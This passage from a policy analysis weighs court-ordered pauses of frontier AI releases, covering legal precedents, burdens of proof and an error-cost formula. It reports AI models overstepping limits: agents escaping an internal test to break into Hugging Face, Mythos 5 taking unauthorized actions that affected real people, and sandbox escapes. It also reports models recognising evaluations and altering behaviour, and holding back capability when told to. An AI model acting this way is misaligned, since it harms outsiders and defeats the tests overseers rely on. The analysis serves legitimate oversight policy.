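California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not approve models and has no special power to delay or block a release.

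New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the law closer to California's. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

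California's attorney general might try to get around the missing power by using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so a judge asked to stop a release would have a specific promise to enforce, unlike the Florida judge. But the developer would argue that legislators chose penalties as the remedy, and it could avoid all this by writing a vaguer framework.

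In November 2026, California published recommendations for stronger rules, including emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals in California and Congress do not establish what evidence would trigger a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure. Testing matters because a developer may be unable to carry out a partial shutdown, as Anthropic was with Fable 5.

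### Who asks and who decides

Under Section 10(j), only the Board can ask for an injunction. Letting state attorneys general ask too, as the June draft did, would help if federal officials ignored a danger or favored a company, but it could also produce several lawsuits over one model. Congress could keep the states' role but send all cases about the same model to one court, and require a verifier's written finding before anyone files. That requirement would partly replace the Board's internal screening.

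Choosing the body that makes the final decision is harder. The Commerce Department's testing center is the obvious candidate because it already has staff who evaluate frontier models. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the center, supposedly an independent division of the department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. After *Slaughter*, Congress would have trouble protecting the center's leaders from dismissal.

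Private verifiers are more independent of the White House but less independent of the companies. If developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier will lose business. The regulator could reduce that problem by assigning verifiers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would also have licensed and overseen them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The regulator would probably also need final authority over their decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy program because the company remained subordinate to a federal agency.

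A third option is for the judge to make the final decision with help from court-appointed experts. The President can't dismiss a federal judge, but the judge would have to decide whether the model was safe, and Section 10(j) was designed to spare judges that kind of decision. In a workable compromise, an assigned verifier would make a public finding, the center would decide under published criteria, and an appeals court would review the decision. The President would still control the center, but officials who overruled the verifier would have to explain why.

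### Notice and deadlines

An agency has to learn about a model early enough to prepare a petition. Merger law deals with a similar problem by requiring companies to report large deals in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days. An AI law could require a developer to submit its safety claim 30 days before release. The June executive order envisaged a voluntary system with 30 days as the maximum period.

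The review needs a deadline, and Congress has to decide what happens if the reviewers miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which the center had to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if the center didn't finish in time. The strength of such a requirement depends on whether the agency has enough staff to meet the deadline. A pause with no end date could instead delay a release indefinitely if the agency were unable to act, as the Board's months without a quorum suggest.

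Congress could set the limit at 60 days and let the judge extend it once, for 30 days, if the agency explained what work remained. These numbers are a judgment. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready within a month, so a six-month review would often end after the model had been replaced. A two-week review would leave little time to build new tests when the old ones proved unreliable, as OpenAI had to do with its hacking benchmark.

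### What the order would freeze

A petition could cover several stages, and the same rule would not suit all of them.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the statute could impose an automatic hold from the agency's filing until the judge rules. The hold would delay the release by a few days or weeks, whereas a mistaken publication could not be undone. For a paid service, the judge could hear both sides before deciding whether to order a pause, and could consider a limited release to approved customers.

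Internal use needs its own provision, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. A complete freeze would be a mistake, though, because the reviewers need someone to run the model and the developer needs to test any new safeguard. The order could allow that work on isolated computers and forbid other internal uses, such as letting the model write the company's software. It should also cover copies and modified versions, or the developer could make a small change and release the model under another name.

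For a model already in use, the statute would have to define the "status quo". If the developer launched without giving notice, the term should mean the situation before the launch. If the developer gave notice and the agency let the launch go ahead, hospitals and software companies may have come to rely on the model in good faith. The order could then bar new customers and the disputed use but leave the rest of the service running.

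### The bond and secret evidence

Rule 65 exempts federal agencies from posting a bond, but the exemption does not mention states. If state attorneys general could ask for a pause, the statute would have to specify whether they must post a bond to cover the developer's losses from a wrongly granted pause.

Congress could also promise to compensate a developer if the final decision went in its favor. That would be fairer, and it would make officials consider the cost of a weak case, but it might also discourage them from acting. Critics made that complaint about pesticide law, which until 1988 required the EPA to pay manufacturers for certain losses when it suspended and cancelled a pesticide. Congress then ended most payments to manufacturers. A capped payment for direct costs, such as idle computers and legal fees, would be easier to defend than a promise to cover lost sales, which could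 run to billions of dollars.

Both sides in an AI case would have secrets. The government might rely on intelligence about foreign hackers, and the developer would not want a competitor to see how its model works. A judge could let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence, appoint an expert to examine it, and publish an opinion with the dangerous details removed. Evidence that the government will not show even to the developer's cleared lawyers is the hardest to handle. The statute could let the court consider such evidence for the first 14 days, then require the government to give the developer at least a summary specific enough to answer. Anthropic could not have rebutted the claim that it had access to deployed models if it had not eventually seen the memo containing that claim.

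### When the order would end

A Section 10(j) injunction ends with the Board's final order, but a pause on an AI model would need other exits too. It should end when any of these things happens:

- the reviewers accept the safety claim;
- the reviewers reject the claim, and a final order that the developer can appeal replaces the pause;
- the developer adds a safeguard and the judge or reviewers confirm that it answers the concern;
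- the deadline passes without an extension.

### Would a pause restrain speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it occurs. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech, that its weights are a publication, and that users have a right to receive both. If a court agreed, the government would have to overcome a heavy presumption against the order.

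*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest example of a judge stopping a publication because of what readers might do with it. The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, relying partly on a law that authorized such orders for nuclear weapons information. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would curtail press freedom. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

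The case is of limited help to a regulator because the judge had a statute that singled out the information, and the subject was the most destructive weapon in existence. It also shows that an injunction against one publisher achieves little if others can work out the same information. A developer whose competitors had equally capable models would make the same argument against a pause.

The main precedent on the other side is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and export rules required him to get a license before posting the source code online. A Ninth Circuit panel held, 2 to 1, that the code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and set too few deadlines. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew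 the opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

*Bernstein* was about source code, which programmers read to understand one another's ideas. The panel did not decide whether code that only a machine can read also expresses ideas. Model weights are billions of numbers that researchers study but nobody reads the way programmers read source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an injunction against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A pause on a model that can break into computers could be defended on the same ground. That defense would be weaker if the regulator objected to opinions in the model's output, or to information that anyone could find in a library.

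Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando said she was "not prepared" to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech at that stage. The case settled before an appeals court could rule. Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic don't resolve the question, since they protected the company's public criticism of the government, not Claude's output.

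If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, a pause that the government must request from a judge would be easier to defend than a license. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court said that a censor must promptly approve the film or go to court, that any restraint before the judge rules must be brief, and that the censor must prove its case. Section 10(j) already requires the government to ask a court for an injunction. MONITOR's approval requirement would need similar safeguards, including placing the burden of proof on the regulator.

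### Stopping a business before a hearing

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and how much a better procedure would reduce it, and the government's reasons for acting quickly. A developer has a strong interest in a product it has already launched and a weaker claim to an unreleased model's future sales. But it owns the unreleased model, and an order would stop it from using its property.

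*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows how these concerns can be met in an emergency. New York officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court held that they could suspend him before a hearing because they had an expert's test result. But it also held that state law violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards. A verifier's finding could similarly justify an emergency order against an AI release before a hearing. The SAFE AI draft's sponsors promise due process, and the most important part of it would be a hearing within days of such an order.

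The government must give reasons even when it acts on national security grounds. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy training site. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A court-ordered pause would normally meet these requirements, because the developer gets notice and a hearing either before a preliminary injunction or soon after a temporary restraining order.

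### Approval before release

Supporters of licensing argue that the developer should have to wait because it chose to create the risk and knows the most about it. If the government must find the danger itself, it will usually be late. They add that licensing treats every company the same way and doesn't depend on an official noticing the danger or a judge being brave enough to stop a release. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a version that would have required the Energy Department to test advanced systems and barred developers from selling them until they met federal criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

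Public trust is part of the argument. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not specifically ask for licensing, but a license is one way to ensure that the standards and audits come before release.

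An agency can license only what it knows how to test. The Washington Examiner op-ed supports private verifiers because the necessary tests "don't exist yet". Until they do, a licensing office would have to approve models on weak evidence or hold back most of them.

### Court-ordered pauses

A Section 10(j) for AI would leave most releases alone. The government would have to single out a model, identify a specific flaw in its safety claim and defend that choice in public before a judge with life tenure. That would make it harder for officials to punish critics or favor friends, and developers of harmless models would not have to wait for an overworked licensing office. If the tests improved, Congress could move to licensing later.

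A Section 10(j) for AI would still depend on officials who want to act. An administration close to a developer could decline to file a petition. Allowing state attorneys general to file petitions would partly fix this, but it would also lead to more lawsuits.

### Liability after harm

The alternative to predicting harm is to make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Developers who expect to pay have a reason to test carefully, even for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and they can release safe models without asking permission. Courts already know how to decide whether a product caused an injury. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

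Liability works best for harms that are common and traceable. It does less to deter a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns. The victim of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Having both makes sense because money can compensate a company for a break-in but cannot undo the publication of dangerous weights.

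### No federal power to block

Opponents of any blocking power can point to the government's orders against Anthropic in 2026, some of which a federal judge found were probably retaliation. Officials with a statutory power to stop models will face the same temptations and have more legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused some of their own work without being ordered to, and anyone harmed can sue.

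This is a good argument against a power that officials can use without giving reasons, but it is less persuasive against one that requires a judge's approval, because a judge stopped the retaliation. The lack of an AI statute also did not protect Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls. A new law would restrain officials only if it stopped them from using older powers to get around it.

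Another objection is that big companies want regulation because it hurts their competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The strongest version of the argument is that Anthropic can easily pay for evaluators and lawyers while a smaller rival cannot, and that a regulator who relies on Anthropic's experts will come to see safety as whatever Anthropic already does.

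Anthropic's lobbying gives some grounds for suspecting that it wanted to avoid strict rules, rather than use them to burden its rivals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. But Amodei's plan a month later would let the government block Anthropic's own training.

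Congress can reduce the danger by exempting small companies. The June House draft covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a small company can publish dangerous weights too, so a threshold based on what the model can do would be better for a pause. Court-ordered pauses are also less useful to incumbents than licenses, since a newcomer has to answer a petition only if the government files one.

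### Competition with China

The other common argument against blocking models is that Chinese developers would keep working during a pause. If the United States is only a few months ahead, several pauses could use up the lead and leave the country facing foreign models more capable than its own. An American judge could do little about a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

The strength of this argument depends on what the order stops and for how long. A 60-day pause on public release would let the developer keep most of its researchers working, so it would hurt sales more than technical progress. A halt to training, which Amodei's plan would allow and Florida has requested, would slow that progress more. The argument is also stronger against a rule that delays every American company than against an order that delays one model while its American rivals stay on the market.

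China also restricts releases by its own companies. Since 2023, it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, although the rules mostly concern political content. Publishing an American model's weights gives Chinese developers the model itself, so holding back dangerous weights may protect the American lead. Competition with China is a good reason to keep pauses short and let defensive work continue, but it does not show that the government should have no power to stop a release.

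## How much evidence should be enough

A judge with the power to pause a model needs a standard for how much evidence to require. Officials can stop almost any model they choose if the standard is too low, but if it is too high, the judge can't act until the harm is obvious, and by then outsiders may already have the weights.

### Five verbal standards

Courts describe the strength of a case in words rather than numbers. This table lists the standards from weakest to strongest and shows how each would apply to a dispute over a safety claim.

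| Standard | Where courts have used it | What an AI agency would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-frivolous claim | Section 10(j) in the Fifth Circuit before 2024 | A theory of what is wrong with the safety claim that is not absurd |
| Reasonable cause | Section 10(j) in several circuits before 2024 | Some evidence for the theory, even if the developer's evidence contradicts it |
| Serious questions | FTC merger cases; the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale | A real dispute that experts need time to resolve |
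| Substantial likelihood | Pesticide suspensions (of harm); Florida injunctions (of success) | A considerable chance that the agency is right |
| Likely success | *Winter*; Section 10(j) since 2024 | The agency will probably win |

The first two rows overlap because some courts that required reasonable cause accepted any theory that was not frivolous. Moving from reasonable cause to serious questions makes the biggest practical difference, because a judge must consider the developer's answer to decide whether a question is serious.

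The order of the last two rows is uncertain. In *Schiavo v. Schiavo* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit said that a "substantial likelihood" of success means success is likely or probable, which makes the two standards the same. Judge Leventhal used the phrase more loosely in the pesticide cases, where the EPA could rely on one side of a scientific dispute.

Even "likely" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. The Seventh Circuit said in *Illinois Republican Party v. Pritzker* (2020) that a plaintiff must make a strong showing but doesn't have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, the usual "more likely than not" standard at trial. Bray (2026) points out in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that probability is continuous, while the legal tests divide it into chunks.

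### Dangerous, false or unsupported

A statute also has to specify what the judge must be sure of. OpenAI's claim that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests shows three possibilities:

- The model is dangerous: even with its safeguards, releasing it would probably lead to severe harm.
- The claim is false: outside testers repeat the tests, and Astra refuses only 70% of the requests.
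- The claim is unsupported: the tests could not have established the figure, perhaps because they used only jailbreaks that Astra had seen in training.

A judge may find that a developer's safety claim is false, that its tests were poor, or that its model is dangerous, but none of these findings establishes the others. A developer can exaggerate the refusal rate of a model that is harmless anyway, and a claim backed by poor tests can still be true.

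An unsupported claim is the easiest of the three for a judge to identify, because the judge can compare the claim with the tests behind it. But it is the weakest evidence of harm, so proving it would be enough for a pause only if Congress said so.

Developers have started to write safety arguments that a judge could examine claim by claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides one argument into eight numbered claims. The third is that severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". The sixth is that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Because the sixth claim is weaker, the argument depends heavily on the third, and a judge could ask for the evidence behind that claim without reviewing the whole report.

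A court could reasonably require stronger evidence that the safety claim is unsupported than that the model is dangerous, because the first question is easier to answer. The agency could have to show that an important part of the claim is probably unsupported, but only raise a serious question about whether the model is dangerous. How serious that question must be depends on how much harm would come from wrongly pausing a release or wrongly allowing one.

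### The error-cost rule

John Leubsdorf, a law professor, argued in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978) that a court should minimize the irreparable loss that its own hasty mistakes may cause. Judge Posner turned this idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986).

A manufacturer of surgical staplers cut off its distributor, and the distributor sued. The trial judge ordered the manufacturer to honor the contract while the case was pending. Posner upheld the order, reasoning that a judge in this position must choose the course that will "minimize the costs of being mistaken".

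Let p be the chance that a frontier model is unsafe, H the harm of wrongly releasing it, and D the harm of wrongly pausing it.

- Releasing the model does harm H if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is p × H.
- Pausing it does harm D if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × D.
- The judge should order a pause if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D.
- Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (D + H) > D, so the judge should order a pause if p is greater than D/(D + H).

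This is the error-cost rule, and its threshold is D/(D + H). The calculation for the old-growth trees, in which a 35% chance of owning them could be enough, used the same rule.

Posner counted only losses that a later judgment could not repair. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond that the manufacturer could claim against, which reduced the manufacturer's irreparable loss. A federal agency posts no bond, so a developer's lost sales would generally count in full. Posner also counted harm to outsiders on whichever side it fell. Harm to a hospital that needs the model to find flaws in its own systems would add to D, and harm to a hospital that hackers might attack with the model would add to H.

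His formula used the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, which is the same as p only if the law forbids releasing an unsafe model. If the law instead forbids releasing a model with an unsupported safety claim, an agency could have a 90% chance of winning a case over a model that has a 1% chance of being unsafe. A judge who put the 90% into the formula would greatly overstate the danger.

### A worked example

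Suppose, for illustration, that a 60-day pause costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, so D is $3 billion. If an unsafe model would do $60 billion of damage on average, the threshold is 3/63, or 4.8%. If it would do $6 billion, the threshold is 3/9, or 33%.

A "more likely than not" standard sets the threshold at 50%. That is right only if D and H are equal, meaning that a mistaken release would do as much harm as a mistaken pause.

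Suppose 5% of models like this one are unsafe, and a test catches 80% of unsafe models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are unsafe and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. So 40 of the 135 flagged models are unsafe, or about 30%. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are unsafe, or about 1.2%.

| What the judge knows | Chance the model is unsafe | If H is $60 billion (threshold 4.8%) | If H is $6 billion (threshold 33%) |
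|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 5% | Pause, barely | Release |
| The test flagged it | 30% | Pause | Release |
| It passed the test | 1.2% | Release | Release |

If H is $60 billion, passing the test changes the decision from pause to release. If H is $6 billion, the decision is to release whatever the test result, because even a flagged model is probably safe and the damage would be modest if it weren't.

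With these figures, the test can change the decision only if H is between about $7 billion and $257 billion. Within that range, a flag changes the decision from release to pause if H is below $57 billion, and a pass changes it from pause to release if H is above $57 billion. A judge could use this kind of calculation to decide whether to wait three weeks for a test result.

A second test can help if it is independent of the first. A model that failed two independent tests of this quality would have a 77% chance of being unsafe, which is enough for a pause even at the higher threshold. But the tests are not independent if the model can recognize both as tests.

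### Where the rule breaks down

The threshold falls toward zero as the feared harm, H, grows. If H is $3 trillion, a 0.1% chance is enough. If H is human extinction, and a judge treats that loss as infinite, any chance above zero is enough and no developer could release a model. Johnson's method for judging experts has a similar problem, because almost no ambitious project can rule out every error.

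One answer is to count only the harm that would result from releasing the model before the review ends. For a paid service that the developer can switch off, that might be a few weeks of misuse. For published weights, it includes any harm that anyone ever does with the copies. A court could therefore allow a model's release as a service but pause its release as a download.

Another answer is for the court to require evidence of how the harm would happen before it does any arithmetic. An agency might have to show, for instance, that the model can break into well-defended computers and that someone could get around its safeguards. This would screen out fears with no evidence behind them, but it would not settle cases where there is only a little evidence.

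The other problem is that nobody knows p. Bray quotes the law professor Douglas Laycock, who objects that the formula's variables stand for ranges of possible developments, which a single number cannot represent even in theory. Judge Swygert, who dissented from Posner's opinion, warned that it would encourage lawyers to present their arguments as calculations. Soon afterwards, in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" and wrote that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards.

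Posner offered the formula as a way to see how the factors relate to each other. He did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket" and accepted that they usually can't put numbers on the factors.

A threshold can still help when experts disagree. Suppose their estimates of p run from 0.5% to 20%. If the threshold is 33%, the judge can let the release go ahead without deciding who is right, because even the highest estimate is below it. If the threshold is 4.8%, the estimates fall on both sides, and the judge needs better evidence or a rule about who loses when the evidence is unclear.

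### Keeping later choices open

Bray thinks judges should rely less on early predictions about who will win. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he argued that an order meant to hold things in place was becoming an early ruling on the merits. His 2026 article separates three things a preliminary injunction can do: preserve the court's options for a final remedy, preview the court's decision so that the parties can settle, or speed up that decision. He thinks the first is the main one and that other procedures can fully replace the third.

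Bray argues that a court trying to preserve its options mostly needs to know what irreparable harm will follow if it acts and if it doesn't. He would use the merits as a "negative filter", meaning that a plaintiff must raise a serious question about them but must also justify the order on other grounds. He adds that early predictions about the merits are often wrong, and that a judge who has announced one may be slow to abandon it.

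This suits a pause on publishing weights, since publication would destroy the option of keeping them private. But Bray's approach only partly solves the problem of guessing p. In an ordinary contract dispute, it shifts the judge's attention from a difficult legal prediction to harms that the judge can usually estimate, whereas the harm from a frontier model is often harder to predict than the legal outcome.

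Bray's advice about learning is more useful. Because a judge can revisit a preliminary injunction, he recommends that more orders have an end date and that the parties propose milestones for deciding whether to extend them. Brooks (2023) similarly argues that courts should consider the "option value" of a choice, meaning the benefit of being able to change it later. A pause usually has more option value than a release, but that advantage shrinks as newer models overtake the paused one.

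Bray also describes a "no-injunction bond", which a defendant posts to cover the plaintiff's losses if the court denies the injunction. A developer could offer one to pay for cleanup after break-ins, though no developer could post enough to cover a catastrophe. The bond would reduce H to the harm the money could not repair.

### What the Astra finding showed

OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, because its early tests had not shown that the model's abilities fell below the threshold. The company treated that uncertainty as enough to pause some internal work, although it had not found that the model was dangerous.

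The early doubt turned out to be right, though one case can't show how often that happens. The first announcement came 27 days before the launch and the firm finding came only two days before it, so waiting for the firm finding could have left a regulator with two days to act instead of 27.

Success on a capability test is more conclusive than failure. A model that breaks out of a hardened browser has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. Astra was able to hold back when testers told it to.

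The Critical rating also describes Astra's capabilities rather than how it will behave with safeguards in place, so in the error-cost rule it is evidence that H is large. Evidence about p has to come from tests of the safeguards and the model's behavior, and those tests are harder to interpret.

Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in is a good result, but no number of clean trials can prove a failure rate of zero. If a model behaves well in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. A test that resembles a model's training can also overstate how well the model behaves.

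Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about how that test related to Astra's training. It also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A judge could fairly ask why this was not in the card on launch day.

The largest behavioral test in the card used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. In that simulation, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, Sol. This is stronger evidence than a few dozen trials, but, like much of the safety claim, it only compares Astra with Sol.

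### Sandbox tests of Claude Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company reported fewer escapes from sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5, and 39% for Mythos 5.

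The drop from Mythos 5 is large enough to suggest a real improvement. But 3.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would escape in ordinary use, where sandboxes should be stronger and most tasks give it no reason to leave.

An earlier test of Mythos 5 was less isolated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

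A judge could treat those nine runs as direct evidence that the model sometimes ignores limits. They are weaker evidence about customers' use of Fable 5, which has those safeguards.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is much less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Three measurements from 2026 suggest that frontier models often suspect this:

- AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.
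- Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.
- Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found awareness of testing in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast, a news site.

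These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that one company's model is more suspicious than another's. A model can also consider that it is in a test without changing its behavior.

cheema complains that Anthropic has not reported how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. The complaint is important because the answer could completely change the meaning of the sandbox result. Suppose, as an extreme illustration, that the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its failure rate in the rest would be 5.4%. If it suspected one in 96% of them, the rate would be 78%. Neither percentage comes from the sandbox test, so a judge could not choose between them.

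A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A developer would therefore have a weak excuse if it told a judge that the model believed it was in a simulation.

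In the worked example, the test caught 80% of unsafe models. If unsafe models often recognized the test and behaved well, it might catch only 20%. A pass would then leave a 4.5% chance that the model was unsafe, just under the 4.8% threshold. If the test caught only 10% of unsafe models, the judge would learn nothing from a pass, because the test also flags 10% of safe models. So the most useful question for a developer is how often an unsafe model would pass its test.

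### Making the developer prove its case

When the evidence is this unclear, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Pesticide law puts most of that burden on the manufacturer. There is a similar case for putting it on an AI developer, because the developer has the model, the test logs and the staff who ran the tests.

OpenAI already uses a version of this rule internally. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, a rule also described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also accepts that false alarms will sometimes affect customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate tasks,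 including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The error-cost rule explains why this makes sense for an internal alarm. Pausing one activity for a few hours does little harm, so D is small and even a modest chance of danger justifies the pause. Stopping a release for two months does far more harm, so OpenAI's practice doesn't prove that a court should do the same.

If the developer always had to prove that its model was safe, it would nearly always lose, because current tests cannot establish that a model will behave reliably in all situations. A fairer rule would have two steps. The agency would first have to show that the model has a dangerous ability and that there is a serious question about a particular safeguard. The developer would then have to show only that this safeguard probably works, or that another one makes up for it.

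### Drawing conclusions from withheld data

A developer that has to prove its case may try to show only its best results. Congress could let the judge infer that any test result the developer refuses to hand over was unfavorable. Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already lets federal judges do something similar. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, the judge can treat the related facts as established. The judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

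A developer's refusal to share a result is evidence of danger only to the extent that developers of unsafe models refuse more often than developers of safe ones. Suppose developers of unsafe models would refuse 60% of the time, and developers of safe models would refuse 20% of the time to protect trade secrets. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance of danger from 5% to about 14%. Under the example's thresholds, that would justify a pause if H were $60 billion but not if it were $6 billion.

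Any inference a judge draws from a refusal to produce test data should cover only the withheld test. Before drawing it, the judge should offer a safe way to produce the data, such as showing it to an expert with a security clearance. Redacting a public report should not count as a refusal if the regulator gets the full version.

Such a rule would also give developers less reason to hide bad results, because silence would count against them as much as an admission would.

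A gap in the data can also be an honest mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, it found transcripts it had missed. They contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A judge should not treat the first search as concealment, but the episode is a good reason to make developers prepare their records for an outsider.

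Serious failures can also be very rare. A safety test with a few thousand trials would probably miss one that turned up four times in 481 million transcripts.

### Triggers from the company's own framework

A statute could use a developer's own thresholds to decide when the burden shifts. If OpenAI rated a model Critical, or announced that it could not rule out that rating, the company would have to submit its safety claim and the agency could ask for a pause. OpenAI could hardly call the trigger arbitrary, since it wrote the definition and ran the tests. With Astra, the regulator would have had 27 days to act before the launch.

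The weakness is that the developer controls the trigger. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later, OpenAI released Astra at that level, relying on its stronger safeguards. Axios may have simplified the framework, but customers who read the article would have been surprised by the release.

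The companies also revise their rules. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for models that could automate AI research or help create biological and chemical weapons. Companies can have good reasons for such changes, since the old thresholds described models that nobody had built yet. But a company could also raise a threshold because its next model was about to cross it.

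Some of the companies' ratings are too vague to use as triggers. After the incidents in 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A judge can see that the risk went up, but not whether "low" means 0.1% or 4%. That difference matters because, in the worked example, a model that passed its test and one that had never taken it were only about four percentage points apart.

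Congress could hold a developer to the framework it had in force when it began training the model. Congress should also set its own minimum trigger, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. Otherwise, the developer with the vaguest framework would be the least likely to face review. Meeting either trigger should start the review and shift the burden, but it should not automatically lead to a pause, because it shows only that the model could do great harm.

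### Experts who work for the court

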